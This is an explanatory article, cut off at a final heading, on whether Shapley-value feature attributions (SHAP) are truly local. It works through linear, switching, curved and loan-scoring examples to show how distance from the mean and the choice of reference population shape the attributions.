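# Locality of Feature Attributions: Shapley Values Far from the Centre of the Data

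## Feature attributions, Shapley values and three meanings of "local"

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a predictive model, that divides a single prediction among the inputs. For a model that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease from age, blood pressure and other measurements, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 43-year-old patient whose age receives −0.22. This number is age's contribution to the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output. People compute attributions after training, often because the model is a neural network or a large collection of decision trees and nobody can see from its parameters why a given patient got a given score.

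Günther and colleagues count SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value from game theory, among the most widely used tools for feature attribution. Researchers routinely call SHAP "local", but the word has three meanings in this literature, and SHAP values in their usual form are guaranteed to be local in only two of them.

The trained model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ features and returns a number. The instance $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is the input whose prediction we want to explain.

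### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. It has since become a central solution concept in cooperative game theory, the study of players who earn something together and must divide it (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In feature attribution, the players are the features, and the prediction is divided among them. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko divided individual predictions this way before SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) existed (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) then introduced SHAP and showed that six existing attribution methods share one mathematical form.

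A coalition $S$ is a set of features that keep the instance's values while the rest count as unknown. The model needs all $d$ numbers before it can output anything, so someone has to decide what "unknown" means. The value function $v$ encodes that decision: it gives each coalition a number. The usual rule is to draw values for the unknown features from a reference distribution (also called the baseline or background data), run the model on the mixed input, and average over many draws:

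$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the instance's own values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the random ones. With no feature known, $v$ is the model's average output under the reference distribution. With every feature known, it is the prediction $f(x)$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

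where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket measures how far the average output moves when feature $i$ joins the coalition $S$. For the fraction, imagine shuffling the features into a random order and revealing them one at a time: the fraction is the probability that the features ahead of $i$ are exactly those in $S$. So $\phi_i$ is the average movement that feature $i$ causes on being revealed, over all possible orders.

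There are $2^d$ coalitions, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. With more features, software estimates the values. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. For collections of decision trees, a later algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid the exponential running time.

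### A case with two features

Let $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$, let the two features be independent with means 1 and 2, and let the instance be $(3, 4)$. Because the features are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so the four coalition values are easy to find.

| Known features | Average output of the model |
|---|---|
| none | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| $x_1 = 3$ | 3 × 2 = 6 |
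| $x_2 = 4$ | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| both | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Two features can be revealed in two orders. If $x_1$ is revealed first, the average output rises from 2 to 6, and revealing $x_2$ then raises it to 12, so $x_1$ contributes 4 and $x_2$ contributes 6. If $x_2$ is revealed first, the average output rises from 2 to 4, and revealing $x_1$ then raises it to 12, so $x_2$ contributes 2 and $x_1$ contributes 8. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ an attribution of 6 and $x_2$ an attribution of 4.

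Both features are two units above their means, but $x_1$ gets a larger attribution because the model multiplies it by the larger number. Because the features interact, $x_1$ contributes 4 when $x_2$ is unknown and 8 when $x_2$ is known. No single number is "the" contribution of $x_1$, and the Shapley value is the midpoint, 6.

The choice of reference matters a good deal even here. Sarpong and Commey take the same product at the instance $(1, 1)$ and compare it with one fixed reference point at a time. Against $(0, 0)$, each feature gets one half. Against $(1, 0)$, the second feature gets everything, since the first has not changed. Both splits are correct for the same model and prediction, and they differ only because the reference points do.

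### Completeness and the null-player property

In the worked example, the attributions sum to 10, which is the prediction (12) minus the average prediction (2). The attributions always sum to this difference because, in any order, the successive changes take the output from its average to $f(x)$. This property is called completeness, or efficiency.

A second property, the null-player property, is that $\phi_i = 0$ if adding feature $i$ leaves the value of every coalition unchanged. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that has both properties, treats interchangeable players alike, and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of that player's values in the two games.

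That theorem guarantees a unique attribution only for a value function that somebody has already chosen, though people often cite it as a reason to use Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, catalogue the value functions in use and show that they can give very different attributions for the same prediction. They conclude that the uniqueness result loses its meaning in this setting.

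The null-player property needs the same care, because it is a statement about $v$ and not about $f$. A feature that the model ignores completely can still change the value function, depending on where the unknown values come from. (Lundberg and Lee's own list of properties includes one called "missingness", which is something else: it gives zero to features absent from the input, not to features that the model ignores.)

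### Marginal and conditional reference distributions

There are two standard ways to fill in the unknown features. A marginal reference distribution draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the values held fixed, while a conditional one draws them from the data given those values. If a patient's age is fixed at six, marginal draws will sometimes include an adult's weight, but conditional draws include only weights that six-year-olds have. Many papers call the marginal distribution "interventional" and the conditional one "observational".

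Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. Because these are hard to estimate, they assumed that the features are independent and used marginal averages as an approximation. Günther and colleagues describe the marginal version as the common one, and the Python package shap implements it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal rule is the correct one. In their example, the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the data contain two binary features that are both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise. Under the conditional rule, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so $x_2$ receives 1/4 when it equals 1 and −1/4 when it equals 0, although the model does not use it. Under the marginal rule, $x_2$ receives zero.

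Marginal Shapley values can also mislead. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for depending on sex. The copy made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Averaged over people, the marginal Shapley value of sex in the copy was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both models. An auditor relying on marginal values would therefore have passed a model that behaves almost exactly like the original.

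Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, say that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the application, and their two experiments support this. In the first, they ranked each loan applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average one at a time. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster, so it is more useful to an applicant, who needs to know which features this particular model uses. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, so it is more useful to a biologist, who wants to know about the genes and hardly cares about the particular model.

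This dispute is about correlated features. When features are independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the others, so the conditional and marginal distributions are the same and so are the Shapley values. Chen and colleagues check this on the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the instance $(1, 1, 1)$, with independent features of mean zero, and both versions give 1, 2 and 3. The values 6 and 4 in the worked case are also both marginal and conditional Shapley values. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, assume independence and exact computation, which removes both the correlation dispute and any estimation error, and still find that Shapley values are "not purely local measures". Settling the dispute over correlated features would therefore not solve the locality problem.

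### What "local" can mean

An attribution is most commonly called local if it concerns one instance. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) defines a local Shapley value as one that belongs to a single input, and a global one as an aggregate of local values over the input space. By this standard, any list of numbers computed for a single patient is local, whatever went into the computation.

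Lundberg and Lee use "local" differently in the name of their "local accuracy" property. This property requires the attributions, plus the average prediction, to add up to the prediction for the instance, which is completeness again. It doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features. In the two-feature case, attributions of 10 and 0 would satisfy it, and so would −90 and 100.

Marginal Shapley values are local in both of these senses by construction. In the third, more demanding sense, an attribution has locality if it depends only on how the model behaves in a stated neighbourhood of the instance. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, asked how local SHAP is in this sense. They asked the same of LIME, which fits a simple model around the instance. They warn that a global reference population can mislead when one wants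 to know how the model behaves near the instance. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, show how easily the senses can be confused. They define a local method as one that explains a particular output, which SHAP does, and then criticise SHAP for failing to capture local behaviour, because it replaces absent features with values from the entire dataset.

A small change to the worked case illustrates the failure. Suppose $x_1$ is −1 or 3 with equal chance and, independently, $x_2$ is 0 or 4 with equal chance. The means are still 1 and 2, so the attributions for the model $x_1 \cdot x_2$ at $(3, 4)$ are still 6 and 4. A second model, $|x_1| \cdot x_2$, is identical to the first wherever $x_1$ is positive. Both therefore output 12 at $(3, 4)$, and any small change in either feature changes their outputs by the same amount.

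The coalition values still differ. Since $|x_1|$ averages 2, the average output with nothing known rises from 2 to 4, and the value with only $x_2$ known rises from 4 to 8. The other two values stay at 6 and 12. The attributions become 3 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ now has the larger attribution instead of $x_1$. This change is entirely due to the model's behaviour at $x_1 = -1$, four units from the instance.

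Part of the confusion may come from how the 2017 paper measures closeness. Lundberg and Lee want a local explanation to match the model near the instance, but they measure nearness on a list of switches, one per feature, each either on or off. Turning off one switch in twenty is a small step by that measure, even though the value that replaces the feature can come from anywhere in the data. The Shapley weights also give every coalition size the same total weight, rather than favouring coalitions with most switches on, so the coalition in which all the other features are unknown has a weight of $1/d$ in each attribution. For some models, the influence of these remote inputs grows as the instance moves away from the mean.

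In Amoukou and Brunel's example, a model computes its output from features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and from features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an instance on the negative side, features 3 and 4 are locally unused, since changing them by any amount does not affect the prediction as long as feature 6 stays where it is. They still generally receive non-zero Shapley values, because every coalition that leaves feature 6 unknown includes draws from the positive side, where the model does use them. The null-player property does not prevent this, because it guarantees a value of zero only for features that never change the value function, and features 3 and 4 change it whenever feature 6 is unknown.

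## How distance from the mean enters a marginal Shapley value

The credit features 3 and 4 get in that example depends on how far the instance's values for them are from their averages. People agree on this arithmetic even when they disagree about what an attribution should describe. It is easiest to follow in a linear model, where attributions grow with distance from the mean even though the model's slopes are the same everywhere.

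### Linear and additive models

Let the model be $f(x) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the average of feature $j$ in the dataset. To average a linear function, one can simply plug in the averages of the unknown features, so a coalition $S$ has the value

$$v(S) = w_0 + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \mu_j$$

When feature $j$ joins the coalition, $w_j x_j$ replaces $w_j \mu_j$ and nothing else changes. The average output therefore moves by $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, whichever features came before. The Shapley weights sum to one, so averaging this constant over all coalitions leaves it as it is:

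$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

Lundberg and Lee include the formula as a corollary and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noticing it first. (Their corollary adds the attributions to the intercept $w_0$. Completeness requires adding them to the average output, which equals $w_0$ only if the terms $w_j\mu_j$ sum to zero.) *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the formula for conditional averages, where the proof requires independent features. The formula holds for marginal Shapley values without that assumption, because fixing one feature never changes the distribution of the others.

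Suppose a model adds half a point of risk for each year of age, and the average age is 50. A 50-year-old gets an attribution of 0 for age, a 52-year-old gets 1 and a 90-year-old gets 20, even though an extra year would add the same half point for all three. With a yes/no feature, nobody has the mean value. If 20% of people smoke and smoking adds 10 points, smokers get +8 and non-smokers get −2.

These numbers are correct. The 90-year-old's prediction is 20 points above what it would be at the average age, and dividing 20 by the 40 years of distance gives the slope, half a point per year. So a large attribution far from the mean isn't evidence of a locality failure.

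A similar result holds for an additive model, which is a sum of functions $f_j(x_j)$, each of a single feature. The attribution of feature $j$ is then $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the data. Günther and colleagues point out that, conversely, if every attribution depends only on its own feature, the model must be additive. Other features can therefore influence an attribution only through interactions in the model.

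They give an example from a model of heart disease. Among the 50 nearest neighbours of one patient, the attribution for age rises with age. But when they raise this patient's age and hold everything else fixed, the predicted risk falls. Changing the age can also change the attributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a plot of the age attributions does not show those changes.

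### The switching model

The version of the switching model in Amoukou and Brunel's experiments outputs $X_1 + X_2$ when $X_6$ is negative and $X_3 + X_4$ when it is positive. The model never uses $X_5$. All six features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so their means are zero and each formula applies half the time. For an instance with negative $x_6$, the prediction is $x_1 + x_2$.

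Unknown features among the first four contribute nothing on average because their means are zero. If $X_6$ is known, the average output is the sum of whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known. If $X_6$ is unknown, half of the draws use each formula, so the average output is half the sum of whichever of $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ are known.

When the features are revealed in a random order, revealing $X_3$ moves the average output by $x_3/2$ if $X_6$ is still unknown and doesn't change it if $X_6$ is already known. $X_6$ comes after $X_3$ in half of all orders, so the attribution of $X_3$ is half of $x_3/2$, or $0.25x_3$, all of it from coalitions that leave $X_6$ unknown.

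The value of $X_1$ follows from the same argument. Revealing $X_1$ moves the average output by $x_1$ when $X_6$ is known and by $x_1/2$ when $X_6$ is unknown, which averages to $0.75x_1$. Revealing $X_6$ doubles the contribution of any known value among $x_1$ and $x_2$, and removes that of any known value among $x_3$ and $x_4$. Each of these four features comes before $X_6$ in half of the orders, so $X_6$ gets a quarter of $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$.

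The table applies these results to the instance $(0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 0, -0.5)$ and to the same instance with $x_3$ set to its mean.

| Feature | Attribution when $x_6 < 0$ | At $(0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 0, -0.5)$ | With $x_3$ moved to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $0.75x_1$ | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| $X_2$ | $0.75x_2$ | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| $X_3$ | $0.25x_3$ | 0.25 | 0 |
| $X_4$ | $0.25x_4$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $X_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
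| $X_6$ | $0.25(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)$ | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Sum | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model computes its prediction of 0.2 from $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone. Yet $X_3$, which the model doesn't use for this prediction, gets more than three times the attribution of $X_1$. Moving $x_3$ to its mean reduces its attribution to zero and shrinks that of $X_6$, while the prediction stays at 0.2.

This instance is somewhat extreme, but the ranking error is common. $X_3$ outranks $X_1$ in absolute size whenever $|x_3|$ is more than three times $|x_1|$, which happens in one instance in six. For about 39% of instances, at least one of the two unused features outranks at least one of the two used ones. The error depends on how far $x_3$ and $x_4$ lie from their means, not on how far the instance lies from the switch. All six attributions are the same whether $x_6$ is −0.01 or −1.

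The source of the credit is clearer if one splits the model into an average, a main effect for each feature, and an interaction for each group of features, which is possible for any model of independent features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) explains that a feature's Shapley value is then its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. The main effect of $X_3$ is $x_3/2$, since $x_3$ counts in half of the population. For an instance with $x_6$ negative, the interaction between $X_3$ and $X_6$ is $-x_3/2$, which cancels the main effect because $x_3$ has no influence on the prediction. But the Shapley value assigns half of that interaction to $X_6$, which leaves $X_3$ with $0.25x_3$ and adds $-0.25x_3$ to the value of $X_6$. Any credit given to an unused feature is therefore offset by an equal and opposite amount in the switch's value.

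The quarter isn't special. Let the second formula be $a_3X_3 + a_4X_4$ with any coefficients, let the features have any independent distributions, and let $p$ be the probability that $X_6$ is positive. The attribution of $X_3$ for an instance on the negative side becomes

$$\phi_3 = \frac{p}{2}\,a_3\,(x_3 - \mu_3)$$

This is the linear formula from the other side of the switch, multiplied by $p/2$. If only 1% of the data lie on that side, the factor is 0.005, and with a coefficient of 1 the attribution would rarely matter. But with a coefficient of 200, an instance one unit from the mean would get an attribution of 1 for a feature that has no effect on its prediction.

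### Theorem 2.1 for piecewise linear models

Amoukou and Brunel generalise the example in their Theorem 2.1. The model divides the input space into $m$ boxes $A_1, \dots, A_m$, and each box limits every feature to an interval, which may be the whole number line. Inside box $k$ the model is linear, with coefficient $a_{l,k}$ for feature $l$. The features are independent. The attribution of feature $l$ is a sum over the boxes, $\phi_l = \sum_k \phi_l^k$, where

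$$\phi_l^k = \left(\frac{\mathbb{1}[x_l \in A_{l,k}]}{P(X_l \in A_{l,k})} - 1\right)\sum_S w(S)\,v_k(S) \;+\; a_{l,k}\,(x_l - m_{l,k})\sum_S w(S)\,P\big(X \in A_k \mid X_{S \cup l} = x_{S \cup l}\big)$$

$S$ runs over the coalitions without $l$, and $w(S)$ is the Shapley weight. $A_{l,k}$ is the interval to which box $k$ limits feature $l$, $m_{l,k}$ is the mean of the feature within that interval, and $v_k(S)$ is the part of the coalition's value that comes from draws landing in box $k$. (The paper writes the last probability as a product over features, which is the same thing under independence.)

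The expression with $v_k(S)$ accounts for membership: learning $x_l$ rules some boxes out and makes others more likely. The expression with $a_{l,k}$ accounts for slopes. Many features, like $X_3$ in the example, do not help to define any box. Their interval is always the whole number line, so the membership expression is zero and $m_{l,k}$ is just the ordinary mean. For these features the theorem reduces to

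$$\phi_l = (x_l - \mu_l)\sum_k \pi_k\,a_{l,k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of draws that land in box $k$, averaged over coalitions with the Shapley weights. Every draw lands in exactly one box, so the shares sum to one. This is the linear formula again, except that an average of the feature's coefficients in all the boxes has replaced its single coefficient. In the switching model the shares are ¾ for the instance's own box and ¼ for the other, which gives $X_1$ an average slope of 0.75 and $X_3$ an average slope of 0.25.

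Gajewski and colleagues warn that SHAP values may represent "average feature effects rather than the precise local sensitivities" behind a prediction. For piecewise linear models of this kind, the reduced formula gives the exact average. The shares $\pi_k$ do not depend on $x_l$, so moving $x_l$ away from its mean does not make the average slope less accurate, but it does multiply the same inaccurate slope by a larger distance.

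The theorem is narrower than its wording may suggest. Amoukou and Brunel conclude that a Shapley value can give importance to a feature that is locally irrelevant and also "globally irrelevant". By "globally irrelevant" they mean only that the feature does not define any region, not that the model never uses it. In the switching model, $X_3$ is globally irrelevant in this sense, although it helps determine the output for half of the population.

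If a feature, such as $X_5$, has a zero coefficient in every box and defines no box, both expressions in the theorem are zero, and so is its attribution. This is the null-player property, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states for the model rather than the value function. With marginal draws, every feature that the model ignores altogether gets zero attribution, so the fault that Amoukou and Brunel found affects only features that are unused locally but used elsewhere.

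$X_6$ is the awkward case because it has no coefficient in either formula, and a small change to it at −0.5 doesn't change the prediction, but it gets the largest attribution of all at the instance in the table. This is reasonable because the prediction would have been 2 instead of 0.2 if $x_6$ had been positive, and someone asking why the prediction isn't higher would want to know that. Amoukou and Brunel leave $X_6$ out when they score attribution methods on this model, on the grounds that one could also regard a region-defining feature as important.

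The proof also assumes that the regions are boxes. Decision trees fit this assumption exactly, since they divide the inputs into boxes and give a constant output in each. All the slopes are then zero, so the whole attribution comes from region membership. Amoukou and Brunel extend their conclusion to neural networks with piecewise linear activations, but these generally have regions with slanted boundaries, which the theorem does not cover. The conclusion is still plausible there, because the mechanism only requires some draws to land where the model behaves differently, although the exact formula doesn't apply.

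### A curved model

None of this requires sharp boundaries. An example is the one-feature model $f(x) = 2x - x^2/2$, where $X$ has a standard normal distribution. The output rises until $x = 2$ and falls after that. With a single feature, the attribution is the prediction minus the average prediction. Since $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $X^2$ is 1 and the average prediction is −0.5.

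At $x = 3$ the prediction is 1.5 and the attribution is +2. The slope there is $2 - x = -1$, so a small increase in the feature would lower the output. The attribution and the slope are both correct, because the output at 3 is well above average but falling.

| $x$ | Attribution | Slope at $x$ | Attribution ÷ distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | undefined |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
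| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.125 |

The instances at 1 and 3 get the same attribution although the model is rising at one and falling at the other, so no reading of the attribution by itself could recover the direction. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues draw a similar case, in which the instance sits at a local minimum of the model but its output is still above the population average. SHAP gives the feature a positive value there, even though every nearby point has a higher output. (A reference distribution concentrated close enough to the instance would make the attribution negative in their case and at $x = 3$ here.)

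Dividing the attribution by the distance from the mean recovered the slope of a linear model. Lundberg and Lee use the same division in Deep SHAP, their method for neural networks, which passes attributions backwards through the network using "multipliers". Each multiplier is a component's attribution divided by the distance of its input from the mean. In the curved model, the division gives 2/3 at $x = 3$. This is a weighted average of the slopes of the straight lines that join each reference point on the curve to the instance's point, with each slope weighted by the signed distance $3 - X$. It differs from the slope of the straight line that starts at the mean, which is 1/2.

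Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, derived a formula that covers the general case. Their aim was to reduce the sampling noise in estimated Shapley values. They replace the model with a quadratic approximation around the instance, compute the marginal Shapley values of the approximation exactly, and use the known error on the approximation to correct the estimate for the real model. If the model is itself quadratic, as here, the formula is exact. Writing $d_k = x_k - \mu_k$ for the distance of feature $k$ from its mean, $C_{jk}$ for the covariance of features $j$ and $k$, and $\partial$ for derivatives of the model,

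$$\phi_j = d_j\Big[\partial_j f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k d_k\,\partial_{jk} f\Big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k C_{jk}\,\partial_{jk} f$$

For a quadratic model, the square bracket is the slope at the point halfway between the instance and the mean. The attribution is therefore the distance times the halfway slope, plus a correction for curvature and spread that does not depend on the instance. In the curved example, the halfway point is 1.5 and the slope there is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 1.5, and the correction adds 0.5, for a total of 2. In the earlier product model $x_1 \cdot x_2$, with means 1 and 2 and the instance at $(3, 4)$, the halfway point is $(2, 3)$. The slope in $x_1$ there is 3, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 6. With interactions, the distance of the other features also matters: if $x_2$ had been at its mean of 2, the halfway slope would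 have been 2 and the attribution to $x_1$ would have been 4.

Distance does more harm in a curved model than in the switching model, where the average slope for $X_3$ is 0.25 however far out $x_3$ lies. As the instance moves out in a curved model, it gets further from the halfway point, so the slope at that point resembles the local slope less and less. The distance that multiplies the slope also grows.

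### Instances at the mean

Shapley values can also mislead for instances near the mean. In a linear model, an instance at the mean gets zero for every feature, even one with a coefficient of 100. The zeros are correct as a comparison with the average prediction, because the prediction for this instance equals the average. But anyone who reads them as a description of the model near the instance will wrongly conclude that no feature matters.

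The switching model has the same problem. With $x_1$ to $x_4$ all at zero and $x_6$ at −0.5, all six attributions are zero, even though a small change in $x_1$ would change the prediction and a small change in $x_3$ would not.

In the curved model, the attribution at the mean is 0.5, all of it from the correction for curvature and spread, while the slope is 2. Near the mean, dividing the attribution by the distance gives a very poor estimate of the slope. At $x = 0.1$ it gives 6.95 where the slope is 1.9, and at $x = -0.1$ it gives −2.95 where the slope is 2.1. For an instance at distance $d$ above the mean, the estimate exceeds the true slope by $\tfrac{1}{2}(d + 1/d)$. This error is smallest at $d = 1$, one standard deviation out, and grows in both directions.

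A large distance from the mean does not guarantee a large attribution either. At $x \approx 4.24$, more than four standard deviations above the mean, the curve has fallen back to its average value, so the attribution is zero. The slope there is −2.24, steeper than at the mean.

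## The view that a Shapley value should compare the instance with a population

People usually ask for an explanation when a result surprises them by differing from some ordinary result. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, take this point from cognitive psychology and use it to defend Shapley values. On their account, an attribution explains why the model gave this prediction rather than the ones it gives for a chosen set of other inputs.

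Completeness matters a lot to this defence. If one loan applicant scores 30 and the average applicant scores 53, the attributions have to sum to −23, which is exactly the gap the applicant asked about. Sundararajan and Najmi treat completeness as part of framing the question. On this view, unusual instances should also get large attributions. In the earlier example, each year of age adds half a point of risk, so the slope is the same for a 52-year-old and a 90-year-old. A method that therefore gave them the same number for age couldn't explain why their predictions are 19 points apart.

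### Comparing with one data point at a time

Merrick and Taly make the comparison explicit with single-reference Shapley values. One picks a single data point $r$ and gives every unknown feature the value it has in $r$, so a coalition's value is just $f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$, with no averaging. The resulting attributions $\phi_i(x, r)$ sum to $f(x) - f(r)$. The marginal Shapley value is their average over the reference distribution:

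$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\phi_i(x, r)\big]$$

The proof is short because the Shapley formula is linear in the value function, so averaging before or after applying it gives the same result. Conditional Shapley values don't decompose this way, since the distribution of the unknown features changes with the coalition.

The product model $x_1 \cdot x_2$ at $(3, 4)$ shows the averaging. As before, $x_1$ is −1 or 3 and $x_2$ is 0 or 4, so there are four equally likely reference points.

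| Reference point | Its output | Gap to explain | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| (−1, 4) | −4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| (3, 4) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The averages are the familiar 6 and 4, but no single comparison gives those numbers.

The average can hide much more in real data. Merrick and Taly explain one prediction, of 210 rentals, from a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day has an average attribution of only 3 rentals because its positive and negative values mostly cancel, yet it has the largest attribution in over 60% of the comparisons with a single reference point. They recommend checking the spread of attributions before relying on the mean, and grouping reference points that yield similar attributions. In a model of personal income, capital gains has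 an attribution of −0.70 for one such group, which contains 4.4% of the reference points, compared with an average of −0.03 over all of them.

Sundararajan and Najmi call the single-reference method Baseline Shapley and prove that it is the only method with a particular set of properties. These properties are stated in terms of the model itself, which avoids the weakness of the usual uniqueness argument. For example, if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature never lowers its attribution. But the theorem takes the reference point as given, so each choice of reference point still defines its own Shapley value.

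### Choosing the population

Merrick and Taly want the person asking the question to choose the reference. For example, a student who gets a B+ should compare their work with submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with the whole class.

They test the idea on a model of loan defaults, with a threshold that accepts 15% of applications. The model gives one rejected applicant a default risk of 0.28. When this applicant is compared with all applicants, whose average risk is 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each get an attribution of 0.00. When the comparison is with accepted applicants, whose average risk is 0.05, these features get 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts gets the largest attribution in both comparisons. The difference makes sense because the lender rejects 85% of applicants, so comparing a rejected applicant with everyone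 mostly means comparing them with other rejected applicants.

Changing the population can even reverse the sign of an attribution. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in an appendix, using the model $x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person with $x_2 = 4$. If $x_2$ is uniform between 2 and 5, its square averages 13 and the attribution to $x_2$ is −3. If $x_2$ is uniform between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. The slope is −8 in both cases. This is consistent with the population view, because a deduction of 16 is larger than average in the first population and smaller than average in the second. But the attribution is useless to anyone who doesn't know which population it refers to.

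### Two loan applicants

Suppose a lender's score starts at 60. The model deducts 40 points for a bankruptcy and 5 for each $1,000 of card debt, and adds 20 for savings of at least $10,000. The pass mark is 50. Among all applicants, 5% have a bankruptcy, the average card debt is $3,000 and half have at least $10,000 in savings, so the average score is 53. The model is additive, so a feature's attribution is the applicant's points for it minus the average points for it.

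| | Applicant with a bankruptcy | Applicant without savings |
|---|---|---|
| Card debt | $2,000 | $2,200 |
| Savings of $10,000 | yes | no |
| Score | 30 | 49 |
| Attribution of bankruptcy | −38 | +2 |
| Attribution of card debt | +5 | +4 |
| Attribution of savings | +10 | −10 |
| Sum | −23 | −4 |

The applicant with a bankruptcy needs the contrast with the population. Information about small changes is almost useless to her, because even clearing her card debt would raise her score only to 40. She learns from the attribution of −38 that the bankruptcy accounts for more than the whole gap, and she can dispute the record if it is wrong. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that an applicant who hears only about near-misses might never learn what else counted heavily against her.

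American credit rules offer a precedent. Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and its official commentary suggests picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who only just passed. For an additive score like this one, ranking factors by their shortfall from the average of all applicants is the same as ranking them by marginal Shapley value. Using applicants who just passed simply changes the reference population. (Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether lenders actually use either method.)

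The applicant without savings is one point short of the 50 he needs for the loan and wants to know what to do. The attributions would mislead him. Savings has the only negative attribution, but putting another $200 into savings would do nothing unless it took him to $10,000. Card debt has a positive attribution because he owes less than average, but paying off $200 would get him the loan.

He needs a counterfactual explanation, which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes as ideally the smallest change in the inputs that would produce a different result. In a February 2025 case about automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union similarly said that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

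### Credit for features the model did not use

The credit that goes to locally unused features, such as those on the inactive side of the switching model, is harder to defend. Suppose a lender scores salaried applicants on income and self-employed applicants on business turnover. A salaried applicant has an income worth 30 points and a side business whose turnover would be worth 20. The comparison is with a self-employed person whose income would be worth 30 and whose turnover is worth 10. Their scores differ by 20 points.

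Changing employment status first raises the score from 10 to 30, and changing turnover then adds nothing. Changing turnover first raises the score from 10 to 20, and changing employment status then raises it to 30. Averaging over the two orders gives employment status 15 and turnover 5, although the model never used this applicant's turnover.

The defender reads the attribution as showing that turnover matters for a typical person. Someone who knew her turnover but not her employment status would expect her to score higher than a person with less turnover, and the attribution reflects that. All of turnover's credit comes from comparisons with the self-employed, because comparisons with other salaried people give it none.

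Critics can reply that her employment status is known. The 5 points depend on an imaginary self-employed person with her turnover, who is neither the applicant nor the person she is compared with. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes models in which features irrelevant to a prediction outrank relevant ones, and in which relevant features get a value of exactly zero. These Shapley values are exact, so better estimation wouldn't change them.

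This could matter to lenders, who must give the "actual reasons" for a refusal under Regulation B. In practice they list no more than four, so an unused factor could displace a real one. The defender's reading is coherent, but few applicants would ask the question it answers. A lender could avoid the problem in this case by comparing salaried applicants only with each other.

### Whether people want this contrast

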